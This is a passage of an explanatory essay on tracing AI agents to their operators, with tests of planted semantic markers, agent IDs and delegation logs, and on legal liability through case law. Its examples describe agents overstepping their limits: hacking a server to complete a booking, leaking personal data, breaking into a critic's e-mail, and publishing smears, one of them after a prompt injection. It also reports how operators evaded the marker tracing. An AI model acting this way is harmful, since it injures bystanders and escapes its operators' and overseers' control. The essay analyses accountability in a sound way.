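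For the others, Chocron and colleagues use markers based on meaning, such as the caller's mood, the topic and a habit of speech in a phone call, or the purpose, layout and style of a web page. These traits usually survive summarizing or rewording, and the provider can detect them with a small classifier, a program that estimates whether a text has a given trait.

A single trait, such as anger, is too common among callers to identify anyone. The authority therefore picks *k* traits at random from a longer list and writes all of them into its message. It tells the provider which traits it picked but keeps them secret from the operator. The provider reports a match wherever it detects at least *m* of the *k* traits.

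To see what the rule does, suppose that the authority uses five traits, each of which occurs in 20% of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. The chance that an unrelated conversation has at least three of them is

(10 × 0.2³ × 0.8²) + (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8) + 0.2⁵ = 0.058.

| Traits required | Chance that an unrelated conversation matches |
|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 67% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 5.8% |
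| At least 4 of 5 | 0.7% |
| All 5 | 0.03% |

Real traits are correlated. An angry caller is more likely to be making a complaint, for example, so only measurement can show how often unrelated conversations match. A stricter rule also makes the provider more likely to miss the right session by overlooking one of the planted traits.

### How well the search works

Chocron and colleagues tested meaning-based markers on web pages, conversations and sessions in which an AI agent tried to break into practice websites. They used five traits in each test, then repeated the tests with operators who tried to avoid a match.

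| Setting | Traits required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found despite weaker evasion | Found despite stronger evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Cyber tasks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The results without evasion are promising, but they come from the researchers' own data, not a provider's live logs. A language model wrote all the conversations. The false-match rate for cyber tasks comes from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text and may have raised the recovery rates.

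Evasion matters most in conversations, where an informed operator escaped four times out of five. But in separate runs with six traits, the stronger evasion reduced the share of hacking tasks that the AI agent completed from 39% to 17%. A hacker might not accept that loss, but someone who only wants a smear published might hardly notice it, because the AI agent needs to understand very little of what strangers write to it.

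### A hundred and fifty wrong accounts

A provider has to search many unrelated sessions to find the one it is looking for, so even a low false-match rate can produce a long list of wrong candidates. The expected number of wrong candidates is the number of unrelated sessions multiplied by the false-match rate. If 10,000 sessions are under way during the time window, a rate of 1.5% gives about 150 wrong candidates.

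The right conversation has a 96.4% chance of being on that list. But without other evidence, an account picked at random from the list has only a 0.964 / (0.964 + 150), or about 0.6%, chance of being the right one. A prosecutor who presented the 96.4% figure to a jury as the probability of guilt would badly mislead them.

A stricter rule shortens the list. When Chocron and colleagues planted nine traits in each conversation and required six to match, the false-match rate fell to 0.2%, which would give about 20 wrong candidates in 10,000. However, the provider then found only 79.0% of the marked conversations. About one time in five, the list would omit the right account, and the authority would investigate about 20 unrelated ones.

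The authority could also repeat the search with a new marker. If the errors in the two searches were independent, a 1.5% false-match rate would leave about two wrong accounts out of 10,000 (10,000 × 0.015²), and the right account would have a 93% chance of matching both times. The errors probably aren't independent, though, because the account of a company that handles complaints all day might match any marker that involves an angry caller.

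The provider can eliminate most candidates by reading their logs, which would soon show that one user was planning a holiday and another was revising for an exam. But this means reading strangers' conversations. The authority may also not know which provider to ask, and each extra provider adds more wrong candidates. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, used models from several providers.

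The scheme fails if the operator runs the model on its own machines, because no provider has a log to search. A company that rents out computers may know who pays for them, but it doesn't normally record what a customer's model reads. The scheme can still work for an openly released model if the operator uses it through a hosting company, which has accounts and can keep logs.

Chocron and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that hosted models are convenient, give access to the strongest systems, and are used even by serious attackers, such as the GTG-1002 hackers. This is a good argument for difficult hacking, but a weaker one for smears and simple frauds. A less capable model can carry those out, and the principals with the most to hide have the most reason to settle for one.

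### Identifying AI agents in advance

A marker search starts after someone complains. Other proposals would make AI agents carry identification, or keep better records, from the beginning.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest giving each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it, an ID, which they compare to an aircraft's tail number. The ID would contain a unique string and could link to other information, such as the company running the system, earlier incidents and the AI agent that created the instance. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already proposed identifiers that connect an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. An internet address is a poor substitute because it may not identify a single instance (*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, 2025).

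Chan and colleagues imagine a swindler whose AI agent uses different providers to create several other agents, which make scam calls. The telephone company records each calling agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links from those IDs to the original AI agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do the same with internet addresses and warrants, so in this example the IDs may only save time.

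An ID is useful only if it reached the recipient unaltered, came from the issuer it names and belongs to the AI agent presenting it. Digital signatures and similar tools can help check all three, but the recipient must still trust the issuer. The system also depends on providers issuing IDs and services asking for them. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments in which AI agents without IDs can still use services, perhaps at a slower rate. This is sensible for an untested system, but it lets an operator who wants to hide go without an ID.

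*Authenticated delegation* goes further by recording that a user gave an AI agent permission to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes three linked digital documents. An identity service issues the first, which identifies the user, much as it does when people log in to one website through another. The second describes the AI agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and states what the AI agent may do and for how long.

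A shop that checks these documents can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that a particular user is behind it and that the user allowed the purchase. In agency law, the documents are close to written evidence of actual authority. But the scheme works only if the user, the identity service and the shop all take part, and the only proof of the user's identity may be an e-mail account. An AI agent that posts a smear under an invented name will not show such documents unless the platform requires them.

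Both schemes usually depend on a company that issues or confirms identities. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, want to avoid this dependence, because people can copy AI agents quickly across platforms that have no common registrar. In their system of *decentralised identity*, the holder creates an identifier from a cryptographic key. Others can then issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder.

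The key proves that whoever uses the identifier controls it, but it doesn't show who that is. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers of their own and copy models at almost no cost, so they add a layer that ties an AI agent's actions to a human, partly to deal with owners who deny responsibility. Tracing an agent to its operator depends almost entirely on that layer and on how carefully someone checked the human's identity.

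### Logs of the whole chain

Identification at the start may not be enough when one AI agent passes work to another. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, recommend keeping records that let investigators reconstruct both what a system did and how authority passed through it.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says that such a record has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the record itself is trustworthy. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent passes a task to a second agent, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, an investigator cannot see where the task began or how the add-on became involved.

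Missing details can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the company requires a manager to approve every public accusation, but its log doesn't record approvals. The log then can't show whether the manager approved a particular accusation. Nian and colleagues would call the result undecidable, however many other events the log contains.

They grade the protection of records on four levels:

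| Level | Protection | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change the log unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint linked to the one before, so changing an entry breaks the chain |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check the record without relying on the system that produced it |

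Checking each action beforehand and keeping tamper-evident records need not slow an AI agent much. In tests by Nian and colleagues, this protection added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But the researchers also found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source projects, which suggests that many developers have not met even the basic conditions for reliable records. When ordinary logs were missing, investigators could partly recover who was responsible. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a related design that links each sub-task to the task it came from, although Besanson tested it only on a simulated purchasing task.

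A signature can show that nobody altered a log entry after signing it, but the operator may still have left things out. An operator with something to hide has little reason to record everything. An honest company has more to gain from a complete log, because a protected one could support its claim that a stranger hijacked its AI agent.

Few organisations are ready to trace an AI agent's actions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run AI agents on shared access keys and only 21.9% treat them as having separate identities. When several agents share a key, even the company running them may be unable to tell which one acted. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting one service access to another, works well when authority is handed over once, but not when it is passed along a chain.

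New specifications may help trace AI agents to their operators. Nagabhushanaradhya's *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes standard ways to represent and check chains of delegation. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says it is too early to judge whether such systems will work at scale.

### The man who opened the account

Suppose the fixer pays a man $200 to open an account with a model provider, pass the identity check and hand over the password. The man is a nominee, someone who lends his name to another person's dealings. His name, address and identity document are all genuine. Suleiman Kerimov's nephew played a similar role in his uncle's American investment.

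| Measure | What it proves | Who must cooperate | Where a nominee stops the trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker search | Which account probably made the model calls | An authority and the provider | The provider finds the nominee's account |
| Agent identifier | Which instance acted and which company ran it | Providers, and services that ask for IDs | The ID leads to the nominee, or to someone who lent it |
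| Authenticated delegation | That a particular user authorised the AI agent | The user, an identity service and the receiving service | The nominee's authorisation is genuine |
| Decentralised identity | That someone controls the identifier, plus whatever others have vouched for | The key holder, those who vouch and the receiving service | The key and credentials are the nominee's |
| Full delegation log | How a task passed between AI agents and tools | The operator and every service in the chain | The log begins with the nominee's account |

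Every measure in the table connects an AI agent to an account, a key or a named user. None can show what the fixer told the nominee or what the company told the fixer. Chan and colleagues accept that people could lend their IDs, though they think some may hesitate because the borrower could ruin the ID's reputation. That risk will not deter someone who opened the account only to sell it. A nominee could also keep the ID and hand over only what he bought with it, which they compare to buying alcohol for minors and think is hard to track or prevent.

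But a principal that hires a nominee loses some of the protection it gained by using software, because the nominee is a human witness. Investigators can offer him a lighter sentence for naming whoever hired him, though he may know only the fixer or live in a country that will not extradite him. If the fixer used a stolen identity, the person named on the account will know nothing.

Nominees seem to matter a lot in the earlier example, where an obedient AI agent smeared the critic through a provider's model and the principal broke even at a 0.31 chance of exposure. Suppose an authority takes up half of all complaints, the provider finds the right account 79% of the time, and 60% of accounts lead to the principal. The chance of exposure is then 0.5 × 0.79 × 0.6, or about 0.24, so the smear is still worthwhile. If the provider always found the right account, the chance would rise only to 0.30.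 If the provider still found it 79% of the time but 90% of accounts led to the principal, the chance would be about 0.36, and the smear would no longer be worthwhile.

The 79% comes from the tests, and the other figures are invented. With these numbers, improving the search alone is not enough. The authority would also have to find out who is behind more of the nominees or take up more complaints.

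Ramil and colleagues propose attaching collateral to an AI agent's actions in advance. A victim who could claim that collateral might receive some compensation without ever learning who the principal was.

### Privacy, anonymous speech and false accusation

An AI agent's ID can threaten its user's privacy even if it doesn't contain the user's name. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an agent's activity could reveal who its user is, and that companies could track an ID across services, as they track people with cookies. If a provider keeps a database linking IDs to accounts, thieves could steal it and governments could force the provider to give them access.

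Designers can limit what each party learns. South and colleagues discuss credentials that allow *selective disclosure*, so that a user could show a shop that the AI agent may spend $100 without revealing anything else. Chan and colleagues would let only government authorities see a user's identity in some cases, and would focus ID requirements on consequential activities such as large payments. Marker searches don't require ordinary users to keep identifying themselves. The provider runs the search itself and doesn't show the authority unrelated conversations.

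These replies answer only part of the objection. A marker search requires the provider to keep everyone's conversations for a time, and the software examines every session in the window to find one. If the provider's staff then read the logs of 150 wrong candidates, withholding those logs from the police only partly protects those users' privacy. A short retention period would protect users better but leave victims less time to find an authority and persuade it to act.

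Anonymous speech raises a harder conflict. Suppose an employee uses an AI agent to publish, under an invented name, true evidence that the company has cheated its customers. The company calls the posts a smear and asks for a trace. The trace works equally well whether the posts are true or false, because it only looks for the account behind them. Chan and colleagues list messaging people among the activities that might justify an ID, so limiting the requirement to consequential activities would not necessarily protect the employee.

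One answer is to let the provider search its records and preserve them, but keep the name secret until a judge has considered whether the accusation is false. Chocron and colleagues would restrict requests to authorised parties, record them for later audit and require review by the provider's abuse team or through legal process before anyone acts on a match. A credential could also prove that a real person is behind an AI agent without naming that person. But if nobody can connect the credential to a name, it will not help the critic find whoever lied about her. If a court can make the connection, so can a government that controls the court, so a dissident has good reason to avoid such a system.

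An innocent person may also be blamed, since an attacker could steal an ID and commit fraud with it, leaving the real owner to explain a technical system he may not understand. Chan and colleagues say that an ID should probably never be the only evidence or be treated as conclusive. For marker searches, Chocron and colleagues propose that providers and authorities adjust the matching rule to the consequences of a mistake. A rule adequate for choosing which logs to preserve may be far too loose for suspending a business's account, let alone for charging someone with a crime.

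Even a correct trace can also mislead investigators about who is responsible. When a researcher tricked the AI agent Ash into e-mailing a false accusation to its mailing list, a correct trace would have led to Ash's operator, who had not asked for the e-mail. The message that tricked the agent could clear an operator in this position, and it may be in the same log used to identify the account. A provider that suspends an account should therefore preserve the log first and let the operator see it.

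## Who is legally responsible for what an AI agent does

Suppose the critic traces the false posts to an AI agent that the company ran. She now knows whom to sue, but nobody at the company wrote the accusation, read it or asked for it, and the company may say that the software acted on its own. She cannot sue the software, because it is not a legal person. Whether the company's excuse works depends on the claim she brings, especially on whether she has to prove what a human knew or intended.

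### Contracts that nobody read

Only people and organisations can be agents in law, but contract law treated programs that made deals automatically as their users' tools long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that every American state except New York has adopted, confusingly calls such programs "electronic agents". Under section 14, two of them can form a contract for their users even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The drafters wrote in their comments that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. They also foresaw that AI might one day produce programs that act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the law to them.

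If the company's AI agent orders $5,000 of advertising to push the critic's articles down the search results, the advertising firm can therefore probably hold the company to the order. Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. Ordinary contract law determines its terms and whether a mistake undoes it.

A human agent who spends $150 when his principal allowed $100 may have to pay the extra $50 himself. Software cannot pay, so the user bears the loss unless the seller or the software company agrees to a refund. Riedl and Desai call this the "errant tool problem" in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) and cite a shopping program that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs.

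Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a much larger mistake in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off outside price data, and the program fell back on a price its programmer had set for emergencies, 10 bitcoins for each ether. The trades went through at roughly 250 times the market price, which was about 0.04 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

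Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had been mistaken about the price. Such a mistake could undo the contracts if B2C2 had known of it. Because B2C2's trading program could not itself know anything, the majority considered what its programmer had known. They did not find that he had expected anyone to accept his emergency price by mistake, so B2C2 won on the contract claim. Lord Mance dissented and would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of such trades.

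The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a column by the technology chief of a Singapore government agency, points out that the majority's approach suited an algorithm that always did exactly what its programmer had told it to. That approach would be much harder to apply to an AI agent that chose a price nobody had considered. Lord Mance's test would still work, because it doesn't depend on what the programmer had in mind.

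Companies are also responsible for what their software tells customers. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Unlike the critic, Moffatt knew from the start whom to sue, because the chatbot was on the airline's own website.

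### Workday and Perplexity

A company that supplies software can be a legal agent, even though the software itself cannot. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. None hired him, and the rejections often arrived within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. American discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

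In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let that argument proceed. She rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), but found it plausible that employers had delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

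Agency also requires the principal to have a right to control the agent. Employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules, but *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that a principal can have this right without exercising it. Employers can switch off features, audit the results, override individual decisions or end the contract. Workday told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". This statement supports Workday's denial that it decides whom to hire, but it also helps the plaintiffs show that Workday works under its customers' control.

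Lin allowed the age claims to proceed collectively in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined them. The plaintiffs have since asked her to certify nationwide classes, arguing that Workday applied the same screening logic for every employer, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the group bringing the age claims. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), and argued there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its software discriminated.

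In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the supplier, Perplexity, has so far done better. Its browser includes an AI assistant that shops on Amazon from the user's own account. Amazon alleged that the assistant did so without identifying itself as an AI agent, and sued under federal and California computer-hacking laws. A district judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August.

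The outcome depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's machine to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. They reasoned that the assistant could not have done so because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

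The judges limited their ruling to the hacking laws and the evidence before them. They did not rule out claims in contract and tort, and they suggested that a company might be liable for access if it controlled its AI agent more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly. The law professor Eric Goldman, whose comments appear with McCarthy's analysis, notes that if Perplexity is not the one accessing Amazon, its users may face legal claims instead.

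Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It had also just blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, complaining partly that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). By 1 December a judge had narrowed the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

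Amazon's complaint reverses the usual undisclosed-principal problem. Amazon knows which customer is buying, because the purchase goes through the customer's account, but it doesn't know that software is doing the shopping. A website can address this by requiring AI agents to identify themselves in its terms of use, and the Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon remains free to regulate its users that way. The critic has no such contract with the company. The social network's terms may forbid accounts in invented names, but the network would normally be the one to enforce them, and it may not want to.

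### Carelessness and defective products

The critic's most direct claim is that the company defamed her by publishing false statements through a tool it deployed. In England, she would not generally have to prove fault, only that the company published the accusation and that this caused her serious harm. In the United States, a private person must prove at least negligence. She could point out that the company gave an AI agent the power to publish, told it to reduce criticism, and neither reviewed the posts nor forbade false statements. Her case would be stronger if tests showed that a one-sentence prohibition would have prevented the smear.

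Negligence is harder to establish when an AI agent harms a stranger in an unexpected way. The Business Times gives the example of an AI assistant told to book its user a place in a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. The user asked only for a booking, and the company that built the model had never heard of the server's owner. It may be impossible to tell whether the harm came from her instruction, the safety rules of the business that deployed the assistant or something in the model's training. In May 2026 a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper on how to divide responsibility among the parties in such cases, but it is not binding law.

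The critic's case is easier in one respect, because the company's goal was about criticism, which made critics the people an overzealous AI agent was most likely to harm. The company need only have foreseen that kind of harm, and a false accusation is an obvious way to discredit someone.

In California, the company also cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI system caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars that defence for any defendant who developed, modified or used the system. The company can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault, such as a stranger who planted an instruction that its AI agent obeyed. AB 316 doesn't create a new claim, so the critic must still prove everything else she would have had to prove before.

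She might also sue the model provider, though *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) is discouraging for her. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. Her case differs in that the people who read the smear against her had no such warning. But the provider could reply that it only supplied text to a customer, whose software then published it.

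Under product liability, a person harmed by a product defect can recover damages from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. Under the directive, judges can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some cases may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

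This helps someone whose AI-controlled heating system burns down their house. It does little for the critic, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of non-professional data, but not lost clients or a damaged reputation. She could claim for a medically recognised psychological illness if she could show that a defect caused it. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so there may be no manufacturer to sue if the company downloaded its model. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases involving AI.

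### Treating the AI agent like an employee

The critic would do best if a court treated the AI agent as the company's employee, because she would then not have to prove that the company was careless. The smear would almost certainly fall within the scope of the agent's employment, because the agent was doing its job. But vicarious liability requires that someone other than the company committed a wrong, and software can't commit one because it has no legal duties. A judge would have to ask whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a tort and, if so, make the company pay as if one had.

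Scholars disagree about how far to take such analogies. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) finds agency law and the economics behind it useful for identifying problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal, has wide discretion or may be disloyal. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work for systems that make decisions in ways people cannot interpret, at great speed and scale.

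Riedl and Desai reach a similar view by comparing the law with the way developers train AI models to be helpful, honest and harmless. This training helps an AI agent fill gaps in its instructions, much as a human agent relies on implied authority, but it neglects loyalty to the user and disclosure to third parties. For example, an AI agent might find the same item at $425 and $450 and pay the higher price because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. Riedl and Desai propose that developers also train for loyalty and disclosure, but they reject the idea that software is equivalent to a human agent.

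In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls the companies that design and market AI agents "shadow principals" because they have a lasting and largely hidden influence over software that supposedly acts for the user. Existing agency law has no good way to deal with these companies, but Lee would adapt that law rather than abandon it.

*Agents Aren't Agents* is more sceptical about applying agency law to AI. A human agent normally has one principal, while an AI agent takes instructions from the model's trainer, its host, the developer who builds a product around it and the user. Software also doesn't fear losing money or reputation, which is why fiduciary duties work on people. An AI agent that obeyed only its user would be dangerous too, because it would carry out illegal orders. The paper concludes that if agency law applies at all, the only plausible legal agent is the company that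 provides the service, and that this company should take full responsibility for what its software does. It warns that providers often use their terms of service to limit what users can claim.

Those terms would not bind the critic, who never agreed to them. But making the provider fully responsible would suit the company if it meant that the critic had to sue the provider instead. In the eBay case, Veronica Zea's formal employer escaped liability because eBay directed her work. That ruling suggests that the company should remain liable for the smear, because it set the goal and could stop the AI agent. However, a provider that trained the model did far more to shape its behaviour than Zea's formal employer did to shape hers, which is a reason to hold the provider liable too, at least if better training would have prevented the smear.

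### Crimes, and the missing intention

Under the long-standing criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses a child or a deceived helper to carry out a crime is guilty of it as if he had acted himself. In *R v Michael* (1840), an English mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse laudanum and told her it was medicine. The nurse left the bottle on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder even though the poison did not reach the baby in the way she had planned. American federal law similarly punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if he did it himself.

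An AI agent is not an innocent person, but a prosecutor hardly needs it to be one, because if the agent is a tool, whoever orders it to break into a computer has used a tool to break in. The mother in *Michael* was convicted because she intended to kill. The child's unexpected part made no difference, because the result was the one she had wanted. But a manager who tells an AI agent to "reduce criticism" may not have wanted any crime, and the agent has no guilty mind that a court could attribute to him.

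Suppose the company's AI agent also broke into the critic's e-mail to look for embarrassing material. The federal hacking law applies to someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's users as the ones who accessed Amazon, but they had told the assistant to carry out specific acts on Amazon's site. The manager never mentioned the critic's mailbox. How strong the cases against him and the company are depends on what else he said and knew:

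| What the manager did | Crime that requires intent | Civil claim for negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Typed "get into her e-mail and find something" | Strong | Strong |
| Typed "reduce criticism", knowing that the AI agent had hacked another critic last month | Arguable | Strong |
| Typed "reduce criticism" after reading that AI agents sometimes hack | Weak | Arguable |
| Typed "reduce criticism", forbade any unlawful access and checked the logs daily | Very weak | Weak |

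The critic suffers the same harm in the first and third rows, but the third has almost no evidence of intent. A prosecutor could look for evidence in how the manager obtained the model. If he had tried the goal on several models and kept the one that hacked, or had paid someone to remove its refusals, that would suggest he wanted something a well-behaved model would not do. A court could treat wilful blindness as knowledge of the hacking, but not as purpose.

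Intent can also be missing in a civil case. In the United States, if the critic counts as a public figure in the debate about the company, she must prove that the accuser knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, meaning that he actually had serious doubts. An employee who invented the accusation would have known it was false, and a court could make his employer pay for it. Nobody at the company read the AI agent's posts, so nobody there had doubts about them, and the company may be safer on this point than if an employee had written them.

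In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) argue that because AI systems have no intentions, courts should judge them by objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. Using software instead of a person should not reduce anyone's duty of care. A court following this approach would compare the AI agent's conduct with that of a reasonable person doing the same job, who would not have published an accusation they had made up.

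This would close much of the gap in ordinary civil cases. It would not help a critic who is a public figure, because the requirement of actual knowledge or doubt comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution, and legislators cannot remove it by statute. It is also a poor basis for convicting the manager of hacking, because prison is a punishment for what he chose, and an objective standard shows only what he should have prevented. Legislators could instead make it an offence to deploy a dangerous AI agent recklessly, which would require proof of his attitude to the risk rather than to the particular crime.

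### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the difficulty goes beyond proof. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly hold a machine's maker or operator responsible only if that person could control the machine and predict what it would do. If the machine learns as it works, its maker or operator may be unable to do either. Society must then either do without such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

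In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He argued that if such a weapon chooses to commit an atrocity, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, because neither controlled that choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

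One reply is that both arguments require too much foresight. The Business Times observes that a bank can predict that its trading agent might lose money without predicting the glitch that causes the loss. Likewise, the company could know that unreviewed posts might contain lies without predicting this one. Sven Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, adds that such machines usually work with people who set their goals, supervise them and can stop them. Those people can be responsible even when the machine chose the harmful step.

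These replies work well against the company, which chose the goal and could have read the posts. They are less convincing against the person whose assistant hacked a server to book her a class. She may have acted as a careful user would, and it seems wrong to blame her.

The law can still make somebody pay in such a case, because liability does not require blame. Legislators could make businesses that deploy AI agents strictly liable for the harm, as employers already are for their employees' torts. The Business Times objects that a company would then have no reason to test its agent, since it would pay the same either way. That is true of any single accident, but a company that tests properly should have fewer accidents. The objection is stronger if the company is insured at a flat price or too poor to pay, because then the savings from testing go to someone else.

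Strict liability can compensate the victim, but a court cannot infer from the payment that anyone deserves punishment, so Danaher's retribution gap would remain.

### An owner whom nobody can find

All of these routes need a defendant. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard put the presence or absence of an accountable owner at the centre of their proposal, which borrows from medieval English law on animals. As Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes it, they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation answers for them:

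| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people copy and modify |
| High risk | Pit bull: software that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: a network of AI agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Weinstock proposes that owners pay for the harm done by AI systems he classes as "Pomeranians" or "pit bulls", with closer regulation of the pit bulls. Regulators would keep the systems he classes as "wolves" away from anything dangerous. He also proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an AI system's owner and permissions, and insurance pools or government funds to cover harm that nobody can trace to a person. For AI agents with no human behind them, he suggests liability modelled on corporate liability.

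The model treats an AI agent with no owner much the same as one whose owner is unknown, although the two call for different responses. Harvard Magazine presents the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, in which an AI has no owner, but they seemed ownerless only for a few days, until OpenAI came forward. The software that attacked Scott Shambaugh also had an operator, who chose to stay anonymous. If rules for ownerless AI had a public fund pay the victim and nobody kept looking for the operator, such an operator would have a reason to keep quiet. The fund could reduce that risk by paying the victim first and pursuing the operator later.

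An American critic who cannot name the operator can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to order websites and providers to hand over account records. She usually has to present some evidence for her claim before a judge will unmask the operator. She must also act quickly. California, for example, allows only a year to sue for defamation. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects the site that carried the posts, but it is unsettled whether it also protects the provider of the model that wrote them.

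AB 316 doesn't help her at this point, because it restricts what a defendant may argue and she has no defendant. Strict liability also requires someone to hold liable, and a prosecutor who relied on innocent agency would still have to establish whose agent it was. The European directive comes closest to helping, because it lets member states use compensation schemes when a victim can hold no business liable. But it covers only the kinds of damage already described, so a scheme under it would not compensate the critic for the clients she lost.

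## When the principal is an AI system without legal standing

An AI agent normally serves its operator's purposes. But if an AI system pursues an aim that no operator gave it and needs a person to do part of the work, the AI system is the principal and the person is its intermediary. It may need a person because software cannot sign a lease, open a bank account or sue. Few apparent cases are really of this kind. Identifying them requires asking who set the aim and who could have stopped the work. If a human set the aim, that human is the principal and the AI agent is another intermediary.

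### The person who signs

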